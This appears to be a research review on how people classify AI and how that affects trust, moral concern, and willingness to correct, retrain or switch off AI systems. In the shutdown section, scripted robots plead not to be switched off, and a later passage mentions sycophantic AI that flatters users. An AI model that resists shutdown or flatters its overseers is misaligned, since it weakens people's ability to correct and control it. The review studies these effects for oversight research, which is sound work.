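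As SmarterArticles notes, the study has several limits. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, so it may have been on their minds. They all came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them to explain their choices. A child might prefer ChatGPT for a question about a classmate's silence because she thinks it understands people, or because she would rather not discuss the classmate with her mother.

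Choosing to ask a source is also different from trusting its answer. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 children aged five and six preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals, but did not trust its answers more than a person's. *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants* found that children chose digital platforms more often than people, but those who chose people rated their source as more trustworthy than those who chose platforms rated theirs. The children had to imagine learning something within three hours, so speed may have mattered more to them than trust.

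In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend. The results above suggest interpreting this finding with caution. Such a preference exposes children to more AI answers, both good and bad, but how many of the bad ones they believe depends on what they do after getting them.

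### When one system fails

When the Uppsala researchers asked whether the AI could make mistakes, one six-year-old replied, "Yes, he just lied." A lie usually makes people distrust the one who told it, but a child who attributes the same mistake to how AI works has also learned something about other chatbots. How people classify a system could therefore affect how far their distrust spreads after an error, even if it has little effect on how readily they follow advice beforehand.

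Adults do seem to generalize more from a machine's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on government uses of AI, including benefits and law enforcement. People generalized an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalized a person's failure to other people. For example, if a program wrongly refuses someone a pension, people are more likely to suspect the next town's program than they would be to suspect the next town's clerk after a clerk made the same mistake.

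Longoni and colleagues argue that this happens because people see AI systems as an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, and assume that its members are much alike, not because people dislike algorithms in general. People often assume that foreigners are much alike, too.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) looked for a similar effect in moral judgment by comparing reactions to an immoral act with reactions to a neutral one. In its first experiment, a chatbot's bad behavior made people think worse of chatbots in general, but a human assistant's bad behavior damaged the reputation of human assistants about as much. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. People did not hold the human's act against humans in general, but they still held the AI's act against other AIs. A name may be enough to make people see a human wrongdoer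 as an individual, but not an AI. These were moral judgments, and someone who thinks less of chatbots' morals can still rely on them for population figures.

Another reason to generalize is that machines can share what they know. *Theory of AI Mind* adapted a classic test of whether people understand false beliefs. In the usual version, a character who didn't see a toy being moved still thinks it is in the old place. Adults understood that two conversational AI devices, unlike two people, may share the same "beliefs". Children aged three to eight treated two devices just like two people. If they think about errors the same way, a child who gets a wrong answer from her smart speaker may trust her friend's speaker as much as before, even if both run the same software. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy.

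The adults' view is often the better guide. Two government offices may have bought the same program, and two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, in which case a mistake by one is good evidence about the other. A clerk's mistake is weaker evidence about a different clerk. It can therefore be reasonable to generalize more widely from machines than from people, but not between systems that have little in common. A benefits program's failure, for example, is almost no evidence of whether a chatbot can translate Portuguese.

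Suppose news of a scandal involving one AI system makes people warier of all of them, and the share of disagreements in which they switch to the AI's answer falls from 58.3% to 30%. Under the formula for advice-taking, an adviser that is right 90% of the time would then raise their accuracy by about 8 percentage points instead of 16, and one that is right 40% of the time would lower it by about 7 points instead of 13. This general distrust reduces both the harm from bad systems and the benefit from good ones, but it doesn't help people tell them apart.

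A human-like manner, by contrast, may help an AI keep people's trust. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make mistakes. Someone could therefore become suspicious of AI in general after hearing about another company's faulty system, yet keep relying on her own friendly chatbot after it has misled her twice. An overseer who did this would be giving more weight to reports about other systems than to the mistakes she sees herself, which are her best evidence about the system in front of her.

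The spread of distrust does not show that people have a new ontological category for AI. People also generalize about car makers and airlines without thinking of them as basic kinds of being. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, adults rated a Roomba, a chatbot and a self-driving car so differently that it would be surprising if distrust after a failure by one carried over fully to the others. Researchers could test this by telling people about a chatbot's error and then measuring how much they rely on another chatbot, a self-driving car and an ordinary spreadsheet. If reliance fell for the car as well as the second chatbot but not for the spreadsheet, people would be treating AI as one kind of thing, at least when it goes wrong.

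## Classification and moral concern

Moral concern for a machine is the belief that how people treat it matters for the machine's own sake. This is separate from trust, since a person can rely on a chatbot without caring what happens to it, or distrust what it says and still think it wrong to torment it.

The usual argument for expecting moral concern for AI starts from the capacity to feel. Pain and fear are bad for whoever has them, so people who think a thing can feel will also think that others can wrong it. People who classify an AI as a being that feels should therefore start to care how it is treated, while those who classify it as clever but unfeeling should care about it no more than about a calculator.

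This argument could fail in two ways. First, people might believe a machine has feelings without caring what happens to it, or the reverse. Second, ordinary use might change how people classify machines too little to matter.

### Whether feeling matters more than thinking

People say that the capacity to feel matters morally, but that other capacities do too. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 767 members of the public rated how much various capacities contribute to a being's deserving moral consideration. Of these, 44% gave emotions the highest possible rating, compared with 25% for intelligence. For free will, 39% chose the highest rating, the same share as for pleasure and pain.

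In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) tested whether judgments about particular cases follow the same pattern. They told stories to 116 children aged four to thirteen and 156 adults. In the stories, a boy pushes Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew is another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The table shows average answers on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

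| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: Drew can think and plan | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: Drew can feel | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: Drew can think and plan | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: Drew can feel | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults credited the robot with about five times as much thinking as the bear, but hardly any more feeling, and they thought the mistreatment hurt it no more than it hurt the bear. The argument predicts this result, but the test is rather easy to pass, because asking whether the mistreatment hurt Drew is close to asking whether Drew can feel.

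The researchers therefore asked another 148 children, aged five to ten, whether the boy's behavior was okay. Children's beliefs about whether the boy, robot or bear could feel predicted their objections almost twice as strongly as their beliefs about whether it could think. But the analysis combined answers about all three, so part of the link may only reflect that children know boys have feelings and shouldn't be pushed.

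A further 151 children each had four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or give away. They gave significantly more to the robot than to a rock, and not significantly less than to the boy. This time their beliefs about thinking and about feeling predicted their generosity about equally well. Some children gave tokens to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching.

A stricter test is whether children who see more feeling in one particular machine object more to mistreating it. This link seems weak in the answers that Flanagan and colleagues collected about Alexa, the Roomba and Nao. In their analysis, the cluster of questions about experiences such as pain and fear accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in answers about hitting the machines (a loading of 0.122, squared), and about 3.5% for yelling at them.

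Age also weakens the link. On a scale from 0 to 3, objections to hitting and yelling fell by 0.14 points with each year of age. On that trend, an average eleven-year-old would rate mistreating a Roomba at about 1.35, between "a little bit" and "a medium amount" not okay, even though she would think it could feel almost nothing.

Both teams mainly report averages like these, which do not show what share of children think it wrong to hit or insult a machine. The closest figure is the 54% who thought it wrong to put Robovie in the closet.

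### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

Correlations can't show whether believing that an AI can feel causes people to have moral concern for it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 2,702 American adults different descriptions of Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant". The descriptions separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI tend to combine.

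An autonomous Corion could turn itself on, and once stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. A sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze came into the room. In the contrasting descriptions, Corion lacked these abilities. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so that Corion had one trait, the other, both or neither. Participants rated Corion's mind, then answered questions about robots and AIs in general. These covered whether AIs deserve respect and protection from damage, whether fairness applies to them, whether they might harm people, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds.

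The table gives the effect of each trait in standard deviations. For the two larger experiments, the figures are conversions from the published F statistics, which compare differences between groups with differences within them:

effect ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ (participants − 4))

In the largest experiment, for example, the effect of sentience on beliefs about good treatment is 2 × √(27.98 ÷ 1,447) ≈ 0.28. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

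| | Autonomy (254 people) | Sentience (256) | Autonomy (741) | Sentience (741) | Autonomy (1,451) | Sentience (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | (0.24) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | (0.14) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | (about 0) | 0.11 | (about 0) |
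| Support for bans | (0.12) | 0.30 | (about 0) | −0.15 | (about 0) | (about 0) |

Sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind. Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience raised it only in the experiment that didn't specify how autonomous Corion was. People told that Corion could feel also assumed that it was more autonomous, which may be what worried them. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans, while sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and had no effect in a third.

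Pauketat and colleagues also conclude that sentience increased moral concern more than autonomy did. The table supports this only weakly. Autonomy had larger effects in the first two experiments, sentience had clearly larger effects in the third, and the two were close in the fourth. Across the six results for good treatment and fairness, the effect averages about 0.28 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy. When the researchers pooled all the reactions they had measured, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, but much of that difference comes from ratings of Corion's mind.

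In the largest experiment, participants felt the least moral concern for Corion when it had neither trait, and they felt no more concern when it had both than when it had one. The children in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's study responded similarly, seeing a robot as more like themselves if it had any human capacity at all.

Defenders of the argument from feeling could attribute some of autonomy's effect on moral concern to perceived sentience, but probably not all of it. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation more sentient, although the description also stated whether it could feel. Stating that Corion was sentient changed perceived sentience about ten times as much as stating that it was autonomous, but changed moral concern only about as much.

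The effects on concern were small given how much people's beliefs about Corion changed. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, while agreement that AIs deserve good treatment rose by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

One reason may be that the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A reader could feel sorry for Corion without changing her mind about her own chatbot. The experiments therefore measure how far concern spreads from one unusual AI to other AIs, and may well underestimate people's concern for Corion.

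They do allow a rough estimate of what an ordinary change in perception might do. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised the emotional capacities that people attributed to language models by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In the largest Corion experiment, sentience raised perceived sentience by about 2.55 standard deviations and belief in good treatment by 0.28. If concern rises in proportion, the video would increase it by:

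0.66 × (0.28 ÷ 2.55) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Few studies could detect an effect that small. The two experiments used different scales, and concern need not rise in proportion, so the true effect could be quite different. But on this estimate, presenting a chatbot as a caring friend would do little to make people think AIs can be wronged.

### What Americans say about sentient AI

The Corion experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit where Pauketat works, found in 2024 that Prolific users express less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample, even after adjusting for demographic differences. The institute's national surveys are therefore a better guide to how common such concern is.

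The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) describes the latest survey, of 1,344 adults in November 2026. The table compares it with the first survey, from late 2021. The 2021 figure for the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests count) comes from the Sentience Institute's original results, and the 2026 figure comes from Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026).

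| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Supports welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |

Only the first row is about AI as it exists. The other rows cover questions about a hypothetical sentient AI, so the 64% figure does not mean that 64% of people think ChatGPT deserves respect. These questions directly test whether people consider the ability to feel enough for moral concern, and many do not. Even when asked to suppose that an AI can feel, about half did not support welfare standards and 63% did not place it in the moral circle.

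Concern also fell while belief in sentient AI hardly changed. The share of people who saw AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but was back to its 2021 level by 2026. Something other than a change in this belief must therefore have reduced concern, and fear is the obvious candidate. According to Gault, the share who expect sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% to 82%.

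Reinecke and colleagues likewise suggest that adults may deny AI moral standing partly because they see it as dangerous. In the Corion experiments, however, autonomy increased both perceived threat and moral concern, so fear does not always reduce concern. Two trends over the same five years can't show that one caused the other.

These results go against the hopes of the institute, which says it wants to build a better future for all sentient life. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect it of overstating public sympathy for AI.

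### Whether concern comes first

People may sometimes decide how to treat a thing before they decide whether it can feel, though the argument from feeling assumes the opposite order. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more mind, and more capacity for pain, to digital characters that someone had harmed. They also cite research in which imagining people being kind to a robot led participants to see more of a mind in it.

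A child who is told not to kick the Roomba before she has any view about what it feels might conclude from the rule that kicking must hurt it. If many children reason this way, the link that Reinecke and colleagues found between attributed feeling and objections to harm could exist because the objections lead children to attribute feeling.

The Corion experiments show that this can't be the whole explanation. Randomly chosen participants read that Corion could feel. Everyone read the same story about its boss, but those told that Corion could feel expressed more concern for AIs. Influence probably runs in both directions, and nobody has yet compared the two directions in a single experiment on chatbots.

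### Concern for owners and for character

People may also object to hitting a robot for reasons other than concern for the robot. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers asked adults to hit Pepper, a humanoid robot. Most of those who stood up to do it said afterwards that they had not wanted to. Thirty mentioned a general dislike of destroying property, and 19 thought it wasteful to smash expensive technology. Others felt a connection to Pepper or a sense of injustice.

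Asking only whether hitting Pepper was wrong would not have distinguished between these people. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, since a child who says it is not okay to push a robot may be thinking of its owner. But concern for property poorly explains why children object to yelling at a Roomba, since yelling does not damage it.

The objection to yelling at a machine is better explained by concern about character, the idea that cruelty to a machine is bad because it reveals or encourages cruelty to people. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* discusses proposals that people relieve their anger on machines that react, such as a cushion that shakes harder as someone sticks more sharp tools into it. It argues that the evidence instead favors the view that attacking humanlike machines is practice for treating people badly.

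Someone can condemn such attacks for this reason without thinking that the machine feels anything, as long as she thinks it resembles a person closely enough for the habit to carry over to people. Researchers could separate the motives by asking about a man who insults a chatbot on his own computer, with nobody listening, on the last day of his life. Concerns about property and his future behavior would not apply, but someone might still think the insult reflected badly on him.

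What people do to a robot under instruction is also a poor guide to their moral concern for it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which every participant gave a robot what appeared to be the maximum electric shock. About two-thirds of participants in Milgram's best-known experiment did the same to what they believed was a person, so the robot result does not necessarily show a lack of concern.

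### Moral standing as a relationship

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, question whether moral standing depends on inner states. They argue that nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so a theory that bases moral standing on feelings requires knowledge that people don't have. In their view, standing comes in practice from how people live with a thing. A family may refuse to eat a pig it has named while eating other pigs that feel just as much. Gunkel, drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, adds that people respond to another being first and decide what it is afterwards.

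If what people owe to a machine depends on how they relate to it, a company could give its chatbot moral standing by making it charming, and a stray dog that nobody had befriended might have less. Defenders of this view can answer that people should also criticize how they relate to things. But they then need a standard for judging relationships, and the most obvious one is whether a being suffers.

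The theory is more useful here as a guess about psychology, predicting that concern will follow closeness even when people's beliefs about whether a machine can feel stay the same. Van Straten and colleagues nearly tested this. The children who were told what Nao lacked saw much less of a mind in it but felt about as close to it. If the researchers had also asked whether it was wrong to hit Nao, unchanged disapproval would have favored Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, and a large drop in disapproval would have favored the argument from feeling.

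The national surveys can't show whether moral concern for AI depends on how much emotion people see in it or on how socially connected they feel to it. The Sentience Institute reports that both fell after 2023, so either account would predict less concern.

### Wrong to hurt, fine to sell

Many of the children who met Robovie thought it was wrong to shut the robot in a closet, but few objected to selling it. Kahn and colleagues treat this partial concern as a sign of a new category, since it is wrong to own or sell a person and impossible to wrong an object such as a broom.

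Adults show a similar pattern. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which Lima and colleagues asked people about 11 possible rights for AI. Most gave weak support to protection against cruelty and supported none of the others. In the 2026 survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 64% said that sentient AIs deserve respect, so at least 49% held both views (85 + 64 − 100).

But answers like these don't require a new category, because they would also fit an animal, which people may own and sell but not torment. If people are applying their rules for animals to machines, though, they rank machines at the bottom, below even the ant in Ladak and colleagues' study.

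Evidence on age suggests the same. Reinecke and colleagues found that older children objected less than younger ones to mistreating a robot, but they also objected less to mistreating the toy bear. The paper cites research in which children aged five to nine were less inclined than adults to save humans over animals. Children may therefore become less concerned about robots mainly because they come to prioritise humans as they grow older, and only slightly because of what they learn about machines.

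For some people, a robot no longer seems like a pet once they imagine that it really feels. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven participants (8.3%) expressed sympathy for such a robot, and one remarked that "you own it like a slave". Few dog owners would describe themselves that way, so the remark suggests that a machine with feelings can remind people of a person more than of a pet. Seven people are too few to show a trend.

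Questions that have no counterpart for animals would provide better evidence for a new category. Researchers could ask children whether it is wrong to erase a chatbot's memory, whether making a copy first would make that acceptable, and whether the copy deserves the same treatment as the original. If children agreed with one another, and gave the same answers for a robot as for a chatbot, they would be using rules that they could not have borrowed from animals.

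## Willingness to correct, overrule and switch off

Suppose a nurse checks a chatbot's draft replies to patients and finds a wrong dose in one of them. She could tell the chatbot about the mistake, or just send the patient the right dose. She could also mark the draft as bad, knowing that the developer will use her mark to train a later version. If the mistakes continued, she could switch the chatbot off.

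If a human colleague had written the draft, these acts would have very different social consequences. Telling him about the error might embarrass him. Sending the right dose without telling him would spare his feelings, at least until he found out. Retraining might mean a week's course, which he could resent or enjoy. Switching off has no close equivalent in how people normally treat a colleague, since even someone who loses his job goes on living.

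People who see a chatbot as somebody might be slow to correct it and even slower to switch it off, but still overrule it as readily as other people do. Researchers have to measure each act separately to test this. They have studied switching off most directly, but mainly with robots.

### Pointing out errors and overruling advice

The clearest example of people noticing a mistake and letting it pass is Robovie's compliment to children on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange. Few of the children can have missed the mistake, since they could see their own shoes, and some of those who let it pass did so out of politeness or awkwardness.

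An overseer who says nothing about a wrong dose, by contrast, may simply not have seen it. How many errors she points out depends on both things:

share of errors pointed out = share noticed × share of noticed errors that she mentions

How often people correct a chatbot depends on how many of its errors they notice and what share of those they mention. A nurse who notices 40% of the errors and mentions three-quarters of them points out 30%, the same as a nurse who notices 60% and mentions half. If people corrected a friendly chatbot less often than a cold one, researchers would need to know whether people were noticing less or mentioning less before attributing the difference to politeness.

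It is hard to find experiments that make a chatbot more polite or confident and then count how often people correct it. Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth but did not test whether warmth made people slower to object.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer, at least for overruling. Participants ranked some options, talked to an AI that used established persuasive techniques, and could then reconsider their ranking. Even without personalization, 26.7% did. Personalizing the AI's arguments to the context changed people's decisions but had no detectable effect on their opinion of the AI. Someone could therefore become less inclined to overrule a personalized chatbot without liking it more, and an opinion survey would miss this. But good advice should sometimes change people's minds, so reconsidering a ranking is not the same as failing to overrule an error.

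*Annie, Are You Okay?* contrasts this result with research on sycophantic AI, which affirms what its users already think. Such an AI makes people more certain they are right, and they trust and prefer it even when its advice makes their intentions less constructive. This problem has little to do with politeness, because an overseer who already believes the wrong dose is correct has no reason to object when a chatbot agrees with her.

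Seeing a mind in an AI system may hardly discourage people from overruling it when doing so takes only a click. In the task about countries' populations, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious rejected its advice about as often as others did, and they could do so without saying anything to it. Typing "you're wrong" into a conversation might feel different, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

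### Training an AI

People behave differently when they know their choices will train an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) showed this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

The researchers analysed the choices of 213 people, who responded to 24 offers for splitting $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. These participants rejected more unfair offers, those giving them $1 to $3, than the other 103 did. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike.

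According to the title, people gave up a reward to do this, but the reward was very small. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average, because the round had only a 1 in 24 chance of being chosen. The experiment shows that people will adjust their behavior to teach an AI, but not that they would give up much money to do so.

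In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only others would ever meet the AI they were training, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the effect. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) then found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew their choices no longer trained anything.

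In most of these experiments, the AI learned to make offers, but in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) it learned to respond to them. Participants who would later make offers to the AI stood to earn more if it accepted low ones, but they still rejected unfair offers, which taught the AI to reject them too. The researchers think people were following intuition rather than calculating. Some participants might also have rejected the offers deliberately because they wanted the AI to be fair.

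The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from their university, WashU. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

These results give no sign that people hesitate to retrain an AI. They suggest that people may instead correct it more than they otherwise would, which is a different problem for oversight. A nurse who knows that her marks train the chatbot might reject an accurate but curt draft to teach it to be more polite. A developer who treated her mark as a medical judgment would then wrongly conclude that the draft was inaccurate.

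How people classified the AI may also have made little difference. In the 2023 experiment, participants rejected offers from the AI about as often as offers from people, although most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine. But participants saw their partners only as silhouettes making offers, so the result may not apply to a chatbot someone has talked to every day for a year. Retraining that chatbot could change a personality the user likes, and the user might object.

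### Switching off a robot

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut shuts down the computer HAL as it pleads with him. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) recreated the scene in a laboratory in the Netherlands for *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* Each participant played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with iCat, a cat-like robot 38 centimeters tall. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy.

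Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch iCat off, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot in all four groups pleaded with the participant, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

Bartneck and colleagues analysed 38 of their 49 participants, excluding the rest mostly because of a software fault. All 38 switched the robot off. According to the original paper, the participants were alone with the robot and free to leave it on, though Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says an observing scientist forced them to switch it off.

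Eleven years later, Aike Horstmann and colleagues in Germany tested whether a robot's objection to being switched off affects what people do. For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), 89 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some people Nao joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept to the task. A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

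Technical problems reduced the sample to 85 people. For 43 of them, Nao objected to the announcement, saying, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!" For the other 42, the control group, it said nothing. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2%). With so few people, the true figure for an objecting robot could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%. Whether Nao had been personal or impersonal made no significant difference to the decision.

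Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two hoped it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by what it said. Wanting to continue the interaction, being surprised or fearing a mistake doesn't show that a person thinks the robot is alive. Even pity may not show this, since people also pity characters in films.

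Both teams also timed how long people hesitated before switching the robot off.

| Robot | What it was like | Average hesitation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| iCat | Clever and agreeable | 34.5 |
| iCat | Poor player, agreeable | 17.7 |
| iCat | Clever, pushy | 15.3 |
| iCat | Poor player, pushy | 11.8 |
| Nao | Impersonal, objected | 14.4 |
| Nao | Personal, objected | 6.2 |
| Nao | Personal, silent | 5.1 |
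| Nao | Impersonal, silent | 4.3 |

The times for iCat and Nao are not comparable. The iCat times run from the instruction until the participant had turned the dial all the way, so they include much of the pleading. The Nao times run from the end of the announcement or objection until the participant first tried to press the button. They exclude everyone who left Nao on, so they probably understate how reluctant people were when it objected.

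The longest average for iCat comes from only eight people, and the true figure could be from about 15 to 54 seconds. For the impersonal Nao that objected, times varied so much that a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

Bartneck and colleagues treated hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed. They reasoned that people would hesitate to switch off a robot only if they thought it was alive to some degree. But they did not ask participants whether it seemed alive, and someone might also hesitate because they didn't want to lose a good teammate or because they wanted to hear what the robot would say next.

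Horstmann's results seem to weaken the assumption further. People hesitated longest when a robot that had shown no personality suddenly said it was afraid, and the researchers suggest that this clashed with the impression people had already formed. If so, surprise can make people hesitate about eight seconds longer without making the robot seem any more alive.

Hesitating to switch a robot off is also different from feeling bad about it. People who had met the personal Nao liked it more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but liking it did not explain how long they hesitated. Among people with very negative attitudes to robots, Nao's objection had no detectable effect on hesitation.

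Nobody left iCat on, even though switching it off supposedly destroyed its personality, while 30% left the objecting Nao on when much less was at stake. One likely reason is that participants were told to switch iCat off but were only given permission to switch Nao off. Participants' average rating of the announcement about Nao was near the middle of a scale from request to free choice, so some of those who switched it off may have thought they were supposed to. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. An overseer is more like the iCat participants, since she has a duty to act and usually a good reason to, whereas leaving Nao on harmed nobody.

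### A robot arm that seemed to die

A machine with no face or voice can still seem to die. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students in Israel sorted screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm that leaned and nodded as if interested. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm folded slowly inward before the motors stopped.

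Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the abrupt shutdown described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw the gradual one. Most who saw the gradual shutdown used more neutral phrases, such as "going to sleep".

The students who talked about death did not rate the arm as more lifelike. Its average rating on a five-point scale was 2.68 after the abrupt shutdown and 3.09 after the gradual one. Words like "dying" are therefore a poor guide to how people classify a machine. People also say that their phone has died. The lower rating may just reflect that the students last saw the arm in a heap.

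Oberlender and Erel did not measure how willing the students were to press the button, and the students did not know beforehand how the arm would move. A gentler shutdown could make people more willing to use the switch next time because it is less unpleasant, or less willing because the arm seems more alive. To find out, an experiment would have to ask people to switch the same machine off a second time.

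### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. People who used GPT-4o every day protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Some users thought of GPT-4o as a particular individual. One, who called it Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described losing it as losing a partner in a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them, so these percentages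 describe a small group of committed protesters.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from a Japanese user who said the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who compared its removal to losing a companion. Other users complained only that the new model reasoned less well.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered the whole controversy, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Another model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories and found a reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to its removal or replacement, in 22,879 of them. The table shows how common each reason was. A post could count towards two reasons.

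| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and responded | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research about AI companions to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. Grief was clearly part of it, but a user can grieve for a chatbot and also be right that its replacement writes worse stories. In 28% of the posts that included reasons, users said that other models were inadequate.

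Grief or anger over losing a model does not show moral concern for it. A widow grieves largely for her own loss, and her husband's death would have been bad for him even if she had felt nothing. Most of the posts that Lai quotes likewise describe what the user had lost, such as comfort, a friend or a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" is a complaint about the user's rights. Someone who begs OpenAI not to "kill" GPT-4o may be thinking of the model's interests, but she may also be choosing the strongest word she knows.

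Wu's figures give a rough idea of how common explicit moral concern was. GPT-4o mini found a demand about rights or welfare in 3,371 posts, about 6% of those clear enough to analyse. This category covers the rights and welfare of people as well as AI, so fewer than 6% may have demanded better treatment for the model itself. The share who cared about the model could still be higher, because a plea to save GPT-4o for its own sake might count only as a demand for access. The planned reliability checks had begun for the coding of reasons, but not yet for the coding of demands.

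A better test would ask users whether they would rather have GPT-4o keep running on a computer nobody can reach, or have OpenAI delete it and provide a new model that behaves identically. People who cared about GPT-4o for its own sake should prefer the first, and people who wanted their companion or writing assistant back should prefer the second. Someone like Rui's user might refuse both, because she wants to talk to that particular individual. The 976 posts in which users asked for long-term preservation don't show which outcome those users would prefer, because most ways of preserving a model would also let people keep using it.

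Lai suggests a direct link between classification and behavior. A study of the companion app Soulmate's closure found that users who thought their companion could exist elsewhere tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved for it as dead. Lai argues that GPT-4o's users saw their companions as bound to OpenAI's model, so their only option was to protest. Consistent with this, only 2% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives. But people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the share might be just as low even if Lai were wrong.

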